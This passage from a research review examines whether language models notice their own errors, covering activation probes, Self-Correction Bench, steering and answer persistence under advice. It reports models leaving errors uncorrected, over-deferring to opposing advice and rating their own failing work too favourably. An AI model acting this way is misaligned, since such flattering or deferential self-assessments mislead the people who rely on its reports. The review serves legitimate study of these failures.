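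The models' replies showed almost no sign of this. The four set-ups without extended reasoning each produced 258 solutions, none of which contained hedging language. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence rating, the models almost always gave extremely high or extremely low ratings, and they were wrong about equally often in both cases.

The same probe could not predict which planted errors would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. A probe that gives nearly every faulty text a high score can do little to rank them by how much harm the errors do. There were also probably few spoilt answers to predict, because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without any planted error, and planting one lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points.

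A probe's high score on planted errors doesn't carry over to a model's own errors. A planted number is often one the model would have been unlikely to write, and the probe may be responding to its unexpectedness. A model's own mistakes were likely enough for the model to write them, which may also be why token probabilities mostly failed to expose them in Cacioli's study.

### Difficulty, plausibility and length

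When the errors are a model's own, the wrong and correct answers usually belong to different questions, so a probe can score well by detecting which questions are hard, without any information about whether a particular answer is wrong.

Kirin's main experiment tested Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs the same layers four times for each token, on logic questions. A probe read the model's activations on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. It predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right, while the probabilities of the same tokens gave an AUROC of only 0.515.

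Kirin then tested 1,164 new questions and added simple facts about each to the comparison, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. These facts and the token probabilities together gave an AUROC of 0.681, and the probe gave 0.683. Combining all three gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so there may have been no improvement.

Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. In 73 such pairs, one right and one wrong, the probe gave the right answer the better score 74% of the time, so its scores reflected something besides difficulty. Later checks suggested that this was partly how early the model would state an answer, since the probe did well mainly where the wrong answer was also the one the model would state sooner. A simple word-based classifier given the same 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%. On school mathematics,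 the probe's rate was 53%, which is compatible with chance.

Yuan and colleagues similarly compared wrong and correct solutions to the same problem. The wrong solutions had clearly higher error scores in three models, but only slightly higher scores in the 14B model. In a reasoning model, the wrong solutions had lower scores, but that comparison covered only 14 problems.

Their attempt to use the probe to choose among solutions is more informative. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and at least one was right for 88% of the problems. Picking the solution with the lowest error score from the probe gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. If the probe, which had an AUROC of 0.956 across problems, were mainly measuring the quality of each solution, it should have done far better.

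Plausibility can mislead a probe even when the researcher has written both versions. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.962 with the premises and 0.817 without them, so many of the false conclusions evidently looked odd on their own. When the true and false conclusions contained the same words with the roles swapped, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises but fell to 0.592 without them. This second comparison is much better evidence that the activations reflect whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

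Length is a particular problem when probes are used to locate an error. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) restarted the model several times from different points in each long, failed solution to find the step after which it almost never reached the right answer. This step usually came late, so a rule that always picked a step at the same fraction of the solution's length was hard to beat. In ten training runs on a 4B model, no single probe beat this rule, though the average of five probes did in one of two versions.

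Subhnil and colleagues partly attribute the probes' difficulty in locating errors to uncertain labels, since the "correct" location was estimated from only 4 to 16 restarts at each point. Still, a probe that can detect a wrong solution may give almost no help in finding the faulty step.

### What the output already shows

Even a probe that reads correctness may add little, because the same information may be available in the model's output, which includes the text and its token probabilities.

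The clearest case comes from Villuri and colleagues, who showed Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each one followed. The model answered YES every time, yet a probe on the model's activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964.

The model's knowledge of the error may not have been hidden, because the error also affected how strongly the model preferred YES to NO, which can be measured from the probabilities of the two words alone. This preference was usually weaker for invalid conclusions, and it separated them from valid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. However, the model always preferred YES, and on average its preference lay 4.6 standard deviations on the YES side of the threshold.

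In signal detection terms, the model had considerable sensitivity but an extreme decision threshold. Moving the threshold, using a single number fitted on other problems, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the model's preferences back towards the middle. The probe outperformed the output probabilities by 0.076 for the 0.6B model but by only 0.008 for the 8B model.

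When a model writes its own answers, features of the visible text can predict correctness nearly as well as a probe of the model's activations, or better. When Villuri and colleagues had a 4B model write its own conclusions, ten text features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the probe did. The model often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text. Subhnil and colleagues found that a probe did slightly better than text features on long mathematical solutions, with an AUROC of 0.81 at both model sizes, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for eleven text features.

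Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested this most directly in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They measured how much activations improved the prediction of errors when added to everything else they could get: the prompt, the answer, token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. The first task was to name an entry in a catalogue of computer security threats, where an invented identifier counted as an error. The second used multiple-choice questions about security.

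| Study | Model and task | AUROC without activations | AUROC with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villuri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, judging given conclusions | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Villuri and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, judging given conclusions | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, its own mathematical solutions | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, its own catalogue identifiers | 0.971 | 0.975 |
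| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, its own multiple-choice answers | 0.769 | 0.808 |

The last column gives the probe's score alone, except in the rows for Li and colleagues, where it combines activations with all the other information.

Activations added little on catalogue identifiers partly because the prediction was nearly perfect without them. The multiple-choice prediction had more room to improve, and activations produced a real but modest gain of 0.039. When the comparison included only the text of the chosen option and not Llama's full response, the gain was 0.060, which shows how a weak comparison can exaggerate what a probe adds.

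This overlap is expected, because the model computes its output from its activations, and it doesn't make the signal less real. But a high AUROC alone is poor evidence that a model has information about an error beyond what its output reveals.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that doesn't affect what the model does next. To test whether the information has an effect, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did.

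Yuan and colleagues tried this with steering. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and moving along it raises the error score. While the model was writing, they subtracted a multiple of this direction:

h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

Here ŵ is the weight list scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the activations' component along the direction, and larger values reverse its sign. The strongest setting, α = 8, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 60% to 64% and lowered the 3B model's from 53% to 47%.

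Blending in activations from a correct solution was worse. An equal blend reduced the 3B model's accuracy to zero, probably because the mixture no longer fitted the surrounding text. Asking the models to revise all their solutions lowered accuracy by 3 points, and asking only when a solution was wrong raised it by 1 point. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it shows an error but can't be used to correct it.

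The experiments do not fully support that conclusion. In one test, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but judging by the percentages, the sample was probably about 15 problems, so the gain would be two problems. More importantly, all these tests measured whether the model solved more problems, and removing an error signal should not be expected to supply the right answer. If the model used the signal to decide whether to edit, subtracting it might just make the model edit less. A better test would add the direction while the model reviews a correct answer and count how often the model changes it.

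Goel and colleagues had a similar difficulty. When their probe flagged a step, one of their methods deleted it and had the model write it again. The share of faulty texts with a flagged step fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve accordingly. This could mean that the signal has little to do with the final answer, or that these models, which failed most of the problems anyway, made new mistakes later on. Kirin's attempts to improve a model's answers by steering also failed.

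### Checking text against what the model was about to write

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found activations that affect whether a model accepts its own output. They inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply as though the model had written it. In the next turn, the model disowned the word and called it an accident.

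They then repeated the conversation with one change, adding a vector representing "bread" to the model's activations before the word appeared. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations. A left-to-right model can still use these activations because its attention heads draw on them as well as on the words at earlier positions.

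The model therefore seems to compare a word in its reply with what its earlier activations were leading up to. This would let it detect text that someone else inserted, but it could miss the model's own errors. If a model miscalculates and writes 16, its earlier activations were leading up to 16, so the comparison shows no mismatch. A correct word inserted by someone else could also fail the comparison. Because the check depends more on who wrote the text than on whether it is true, success with planted errors may again overstate how well a model detects its own.

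The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, and weaker in others. The researchers describe such abilities as highly unreliable and dependent on context. They also note that several mechanisms could produce the results. For example, the added vector might just make bread seem relevant to the conversation.

Replication attempts have focused on a related experiment, in which the researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. Under the best conditions, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected thought and named the concept in about 20% of trials. An independent attempt with Llama-3.1-405B found no such case in 400 trials, but it tested only two concepts and used a compressed version of the model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) had partial success with other large open models, which could detect that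 something was unusual but could not identify it.

We can infer little about the "bread" experiment from these results. In Claude, the layer that mattered most for disowning the word was earlier than the one that mattered most for noticing an injected thought, so a model could have one ability without the other.

### What a probe result allows one to infer

If a probe can tell wrong texts from correct ones that it wasn't trained on, the two kinds of text produce different activations at the place the probe reads. Whether the model has detected the error depends on what else differs between the texts. The best evidence comes from comparing two versions of the same text when neither wording nor plausibility reveals which is wrong. Villuri and colleagues come close to this by swapping roles. For a model's own errors, the nearest equivalent is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same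 question, and the results are weaker and less consistent.

Even a well-controlled positive result does not explain why the model left the error unchanged. The signal may never reach the decision, as in the arithmetic circuit, or it may reach it but fall below the threshold, as in the model that always answered YES. Output probabilities can help distinguish these cases. If they also differ between wrong and correct answers, the signal has reached the network's output, and the threshold is the more likely explanation.

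A negative result is harder to interpret, because the probe may have been unsuited to the task. In a study by Sun and colleagues, a probe that treated the ten digits as points on a straight line found almost nothing, but one that arranged them in a circle read them from the same activations with about 92% accuracy. The training labels also matter. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same activations in different ways, and the probes differed on which kind of failed solution looked more likely to be correct.

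Villuri and colleagues also asked Qwen3-0.6B to check where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. For two or three moves, the probe had an AUROC of 0.704, although the model again answered YES every time. For four to six moves, the probe's AUROC was 0.581, and that of the output probabilities was 0.538. The probe could evidently find a signal on the shorter paths, so on the longer ones the model had probably not worked out the ant's position well enough to register that the stated position was wrong.

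## Why models correct a user's error but leave the same error in their own text

A model's behaviour, like its activations, can show that it is able to correct an error it leaves unchanged. Tsui's Self-Correction Bench, the source of the "1 + 1 = 3" example, places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. Models correct the error far more often when it is in the user's message, and Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot.

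### Self-Correction Bench

The benchmark has three sets of planted errors. The easiest contains 286 one-line questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. The second contains 1,313 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. A language model inserted one mistake into each solution and carried it through to a wrong answer. The third contains 448 harder problems with more realistic errors. One solution gives the number of ways to order five people as 5!/2 = 60 instead of 5! = 120.

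Tsui tested 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning, at temperature 0 and with at most 1,024 tokens per reply. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply reached the right answer. A model responds to an error in the user's message in a new turn, but when the error is in its own turn, it either continues from the end of the wrong text or ends the turn there.

The measure is

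blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 20% of cases when the error is in its own turn and 80% when the error is in the user's message, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The share of errors that remain in the model's own turn is a separate measure, which here is 80%. A blind spot of 0 means the error's location makes no difference, and a negative value means the model does better with errors in its own turn.

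| Planted errors | Right answer, error in user's message | Right answer, error in model's turn | Right answer, error in model's turn followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spots calculated from the averages in the table are 45%, 79% and 68%. Tsui's overall figure for the 14 models is 64.5%. The overall pattern stayed the same at a temperature of 0.6 and with a limit of 4,096 tokens on the harder problems, so sampling noise and lack of space are poor explanations for it.

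Models differ widely in how often they correct their own errors. On the one-line questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%. Proprietary models have the blind spot too. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, corrected 99.7% of the one-line errors when they were in the user's message but only 42.7% when they were in its own turn.

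Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can make a small gap look large. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of errors in the user's message and 2.0% in its own turn, which is a gap of only 16 percentage points but a blind spot of 89%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger gap on the one-line questions, 57 percentage points, but a smaller blind spot of 57%.

### The role of training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples developers use to turn a base model into a chatbot. The people who write and rate these examples prefer polished answers, so the model rarely sees a reply that makes a mistake and then corrects it. Ordinary fine-tuning data therefore contain almost no correction markers, words such as "Wait" or "However" that introduce a change of mind.

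To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem and sometimes corrects itself. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%, from about 90% to 22%. The model corrected many more mathematical errors even though more than 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting errors rather than more mathematics. In a comparison run, a large share of the improvement appeared to come from the error-correction content in the traces.

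Part of the 76.0% improvement comes from the model correcting fewer of the user's errors. On school mathematics, fine-tuning raised the correction rate from 1.9% to 36.3% in the model's own turn but lowered it from 65.2% to 55.6% in the user's message. The blind spot after fine-tuning was 35%. It would have been 44% if the rate for the user's errors had stayed at 65.2%, so most of the improvement came from the model correcting more errors in its own turn.

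Other work supports the emphasis on data. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They studied 18 runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, on base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". The word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, introduced it in 13 of 14 models. The word is not essential for solving problems, since accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points across the 18 reinforcement learning runs.

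### Steering the model's sense of whose text it is

Fine-tuning changes many things in a model at once. For a more specific test, Tsui looked for a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that distinguishes text in the model's turn from the same text in the user's message. Tsui then steered against this conversational-role direction at layer 13 while the model processed an error in its own turn:

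h′ = h − |α| r

Here r is the direction, and |α| sets how far the activations move towards their state for a user's message. The text stays the same.

Steering raised Llama's correction rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8% at a strength of 3 and to 31.4% at a strength of 5. A random direction of equal length had almost no effect, and steering the opposite way reduced the rate to nearly zero. At best, steering closed just under half of the gap between the original rate and the 65.2% that Llama achieved on errors in the user's message.

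The direction came from the school mathematics problems but also worked on the others. On the one-line questions, Llama's correction rate rose from 13.6% to 48.6% at a strength of 3, then fell to 27.3% at 5. At the higher strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if its own text were a message to answer. Qwen showed no clear effect on these questions, where its blind spot was only 18%.

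The direction therefore affects correction, but it is less clear how. Steering could help the model judge the text, or just make the model less likely to end its turn. The benchmark contains only wrong text, so it can't show whether a steered model would also start changing correct answers.

### Why "Wait" seems to use a separate pathway

Adding "Wait" after the wrong text is the simplest intervention in the study and the most effective. It reduces the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to 6.9%, without any training. "But" and "However" also help, though less than "Wait" on mathematics. On the school problems, "Wait" raises accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, "But" to 61.1%, and "However" to 60.2%.

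"Wait" raises correction but hardly moves the activations along the conversational-role direction, which suggests that it works through a separate pathway rather than by making the model treat its text as a user's. Tsui measured this movement on the same scale as α. It averaged −0.09 in Llama and −0.01 in Qwen, while the clearest steering effects came at about −3. The measurement covers one layer in two small models, so "Wait" could still affect the representation of roles elsewhere in the network.

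Tsui suggests that the second pathway comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. Writers often reconsider after "Wait", and a model can learn this pattern. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that partly pretrained models could already correct some planted errors, even without a trigger word. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a steering vector that makes a model backtrack more often, and attributes this behaviour to representations that the base model already has.

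A model can learn what usually follows a word that it rarely writes, so this suggestion is consistent with the history of OLMo-3, an open model whose training stages are public. According to Kou and colleagues, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining. The rate rose to 4.03 only after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces.

Part of the effect may come from making the model write more. A model can easily end its turn after "The answer is 3." It can hardly stop after "The answer is 3. Wait", and solving the problem again is a natural way to continue. "Wait", "But" and "However" all signal a change of direction, so comparing them with a neutral word such as "Next" would show how much of the gain comes from continuing alone.

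A "Wait" that the model writes itself also gives some evidence that the text contains an error, while one that an experimenter adds to every text does not. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 a series of correct steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, the base model wrote it after 47.1% of the texts with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. If writing "wait" counts as a detection, d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, meaning the model became better at separating wrong steps from correct ones, and c fell from 0.46 to 0.01, meaning it also became readier to question any step.

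### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have a small or even negative blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, fine-tuned on reasoning traces, corrected 91.6% of the school mathematics errors when they appeared in its own turn and 88.9% when they appeared in the user's message. Its blind spot was therefore −3%, compared with 69% for the model it was built from. Reasoning models often start with a correction marker. Phi-4-reasoning-plus began 86.1% of its continuations on the one-line questions with "Wait,".

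The Qwen3 models allow a closer comparison because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases when the error was in its own turn, averaged over the three sets. This rose to 84.3% with reasoning on, and to 86.8% with reasoning off but "Wait" added. A lack of knowledge in the weights therefore can't explain the missing corrections. But some of the gain may come from solving the problem again rather than noticing the error.

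Success on planted errors is also weak evidence of how often reasoning models change their own answers. *First Try Matters* reported that these models mostly confirm their answers.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a theory of both the blind spot and the effect of "Wait". In their theory, a matrix describes how a small change in a model's activations grows or fades as the model continues writing. The matrix's spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1 if such changes eventually fade. They argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a marker of strength κ triggers correction when κ is greater than (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ).

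The formula is useless for the cases it should explain. If ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any marker should work. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous in this case. They reproduce the effect of "Wait" with ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot to remove. In their proof, they also derive that κ must be below the threshold, but then state the opposite.

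The paper's data are also unconvincing because they are inconsistent. Its main results give an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, identical to Tsui's average for 14, but its separate figures for those four models average about 36%. The theory and its experiments therefore provide no usable evidence about what causes the blind spot.

### What else changes when the error moves

Tsui concludes that the models can correct errors in their own text but don't activate this ability. The models can at least find the right answer for many of the planted errors, but that doesn't show that they noticed the errors in their own turn and chose to leave them.

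Tsui's comparison moves the error between the user's message and the model's own turn, which changes both the apparent author and the point at which the model starts writing. The model has to begin a reply after a user's message, but it can stop after a complete answer in its own turn. The gap in correction could therefore come from either change.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating them, because the models it tested always had to give a rating. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for software problems and rated how likely they were to be correct. Its ratings distinguished working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch was in a user's message in a new conversation, 0.92 when it was in GPT-5's own previous turn, and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated it in one reply.

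Assuming the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, d′ fell from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. GPT-5 raised its ratings mainly for its failing patches, so the ratings contained less information about which patches were wrong. Reluctance to criticise its own work is not enough to explain this, because a shift in the criterion alone would have left d′ unchanged.

Telling models who wrote the text mattered much less. In a related test with insecure code, telling models that they or another model had written a patch typically changed average risk ratings by less than half a point out of 10. The bias also often disappeared when the model had not written the text. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in Claude's own turn.

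This seems to conflict with Tsui's results, in which the models had not written the planted errors either but still left most of them uncorrected. The request for a rating may explain the difference. If so, much of Tsui's gap comes from letting the model end its turn, and less of it from the model believing it wrote the text. However, the tasks differ in many other ways, and Khullar and colleagues did find a bias towards other authors' actions in some computer-use scenarios.

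*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) puts more weight on the role to which a claim is attributed. It relabels a wrong claim from an agent's reasoning as coming from an outside source, such as the user or a software tool. When the claim stays in the agent's own reasoning and the prompt asks for an audit, the agent usually works out the answer again but rarely identifies and rejects the wrong claim. According to the paper, this happens because instruction tuning teaches models to respond to outside content and gives them little practice in criticising their own reasoning. The most effective label varies with the model and the subject.

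Tsui's scoring adds another ambiguity. A model that overlooks the user's "3" but answers the question correctly gets full credit, while one that flags the error and then miscalculates gets none. The blind spot therefore measures how often a model ends up with the right answer, not how often it notices or edits an error. Without correct texts for comparison, d′ and c can't be calculated either.

### Errors the models made themselves

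Planted errors suit the experiment because the experimenter can choose ones that the model is able to fix. To see how far the result extends, Tsui also moved errors that models had made themselves into the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of errors. Llama-3.1-8B caught 9.9% of its 274 mathematical errors, compared with 65.2% of the planted errors in school mathematics. Difficulty accounts for only a little of this gap, since Llama's rate was still 12.4% without the olympiad-level problems.

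Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on unused ability. If a model corrects an error in the user's message that it left in its own text, it was able to correct it. If it fails in both places, it may lack the necessary knowledge, or have it and not use it. The remaining 89% to 96% of errors therefore can't be assigned to either explanation, and a more explicit request or more room to reason might lead to further corrections.

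The lower bound applies to reaching the right answer, not to noticing the error. Some samples are also small. Qwen2.5-7B caught about four of its 76 factual errors, or 5.3%, with a margin of error of 5.1 points.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, measured how much a new attempt achieves by itself. The experiment used mathematics problems that each of four models solved in some runs and failed in others. The models stated their confidence after every step, and another model located the first wrong step in each failed solution. Theron cut each failed solution off at that step and had the model continue it eight times. In some versions, Theron added a sentence beginning with "Wait" that identified the step containing an error, and in others, replaced the stated confidence with 95% or 10%.

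| Model | Errors corrected, text unchanged | Errors corrected, "Wait" sentence | Errors corrected, 10% confidence | Correct solutions kept, 95% confidence | Correct solutions kept, 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 37.0% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 13.3% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 43.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

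The last two columns come from solutions that were correct up to the cut. A "correction" means the continuation reached the right final answer.

The "Wait" sentence helped all four models, but at least 57% of continuations still ended in a wrong answer, even though the model had the location of the error and had solved the same problem in another run. A reminder therefore helps models correct their own errors much less than Tsui's 89.3% might suggest. The Phi-4 figures are the least certain because they come from only 25 solutions.

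The 10% tag does not indicate what is wrong. Compared with the 95% tag, it raised correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points but also spoilt some solutions that had been correct so far. For Llama, the gain on wrong steps was 10.2 points and the loss on correct ones was 13.0, so the tag would help overall only if more than 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the tagged steps were wrong. Theron did not test the "Wait" sentence on correct solutions, so its effect on them is unknown.

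Theron concludes that the main obstacle is noticing the error. At the first wrong step, the models' average stated confidence was still between 95% and 100%, and it hardly distinguished wrong steps from correct ones. But their behaviour suggests that noticing is not the only obstacle. In one version, the models were instructed to re-examine earlier steps if their confidence was below 50%. With a 95% confidence tag, Llama backtracked in 49.1% of continuations after a wrong step and in at most 4.5% after a correct one. It evidently responded to many of the errors, though perhaps only when later steps produced something odd. With a 10% tag, the rates were 92.3% and 91.7%, so the tag made Llama backtrack almost every time, whether or not the step was wrong.

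When explicitly asked to revise their answers, models can also show that they distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Tao and colleagues found that models revised wrong answers to mathematics questions roughly 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones. A model's edits can therefore show a sensitivity to errors that its stated confidence does not reflect.

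## Why models keep an answer they have already given

Many wrong answers in Tao's study survived the review. One reason may be that the model can see its earlier answer during the review. An experimenter can test this by leaving that answer out of the context, because a language model has no other memory of earlier turns. The same test is hard to run with people, who remember what they said.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

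In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B a set of 2,000 questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The model answered with a letter, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two letters, rescaled to match how often it was right. They didn't show Gemma this number, so the measurement couldn't influence what it did next.

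In the second turn, Gemma saw the question again, along with either the letter it had chosen or "xx" in its place. It then received a message with advice supposedly from another language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented this adviser and made its answer agree with Gemma's first answer, oppose it, or read "xx", which they call neutral advice. Gemma then gave a final answer.

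Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it could not, averaged over opposing, neutral and agreeing advice. When the answer was visible, Gemma changed it in 39.2% of cases after opposing advice and never after neutral or agreeing advice. When the answer was hidden, Gemma changed it in 85.0% of cases after opposing advice and almost never after agreeing advice. The 32.5% average implies a rate of about 12% after neutral advice.

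That 12% is the baseline, because when both the first answer and the advice read "xx", Gemma has nothing new to go on. A different answer can only come from sampling noise (the temperature was 1.0) or from the changed wording of the prompt. Sampling noise mostly affects uncertain answers. On the study's scale, 60% confidence corresponds to a sampling probability of about 79%, and two independent draws would disagree 33% of the time. At 80% confidence, they would disagree only 2% of the time. Changes in this condition did become rarer as confidence rose. Kumaran and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so they can't separate the effect of sampling noise from that of the prompt's wording.

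Gemma's confidence in its earlier answer was 0.21 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when that answer was visible, although showing it added no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on human memory. The rise in confidence is better evidence of a bias than keeping a visible answer after neutral advice, which is not a mistake in itself because such advice gives no reason to change the answer.

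About a quarter of Gemma's first answers were probably wrong, and it kept all of these when it could see its first answer and the advice was neutral. Gemma had some information about which answers were wrong. On a separate set of 40,000 questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88. But when there are only two options, a doubtful answer is usually still more likely to be right than the other option, so this information rarely gives a reason to switch.

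The exception is an answer that sampling picked despite its low probability. Gemma evidently kept these answers too, so an error introduced by sampling can persist. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a strong effect of recorded choices in a game with ten numbered options. The researchers let sampling pick an option and wrote it into the conversation. The model's later preference matched that choice in about 99% of cases, and its explanations followed the choice too. Because the game had no right answer and rewarded consistency, this is evidence that the model commits to a recorded choice, but not that it refuses to correct mistakes.

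### Copying and authorship

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying its earlier letter without considering the question again. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted errors but 8.8% of its own correct answers, so it must have used the question. Treated as hit and false-alarm rates, these figures give a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about 0.35.

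Gemma still kept a quarter of the wrong answers on a task it could do perfectly. Both rates are averages over all three kinds of advice, so Gemma may have kept some of those answers because of the advice. Copying could also matter more on difficult questions, which this test did not cover.

Another possible explanation was that models trust text in their context more than facts they have to recall. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed 400 latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. Gemma changed 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones, so most of the effect remained.

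The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of the answers it was shown and 31.3% of those hidden from it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive to stay consistent with the model's own choices.

In Khullar's tests, by contrast, naming a different author barely changed how models rated a patch. The difference may come from the tasks, because a model can judge a patch by reading it, but with a single-letter answer it can only consider who chose the letter. Gemma was also told that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave it a reason to ignore that model's answer. A fairer comparison would add the same warning to Gemma's own answers.

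Three other models also changed their answers less often when shown their first answer. The rate fell by 15.3 percentage points in GPT-4o, 16.7 in Gemma 3 27B and 24.5 in o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could not use the advice sensibly, changing its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed.

### Why a fixed unwillingness to change is not enough

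If Gemma were simply unwilling to change its answers, it would also resist opposing advice. Instead, it reacted to such advice far too strongly.

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends a. Bayes' rule gives the confidence Gemma should have in b afterwards:

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

Gemma should keep b. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

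When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually changed that answer if a 70% accurate adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 96%. The threshold was 92% for a 60% accurate adviser and 77% for a 50% accurate one, whose advice should have had no influence because it was no better than a coin toss. Overall, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while agreeing advice raised it only 1.10 times as much.

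When Gemma's first answer was visible to it, the two biases partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in that answer was 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden but only 0.09 too high when it was visible. Showing the answer therefore made Gemma less likely to change it and, in this condition, better calibrated.

GPT-4o shows the clearest contrast. With its answer visible, it changed 0.7% of answers after neutral advice and 83.8% after opposing advice. Its criterion for changing an answer evidently depends on what prompts the change. Review instructions that hint at a mistake are therefore a poor test of whether a model notices its own errors, because the model may just be responding to the hint. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer to others, but they did not test this.

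### Training that leads to unchanged revisions

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that fine-tuning a model on correction examples can teach it to leave its answers unchanged. Tsui later traced the self-correction blind spot to a lack of such examples in fine-tuning data, but the earlier result suggests that adding them may not fix it.

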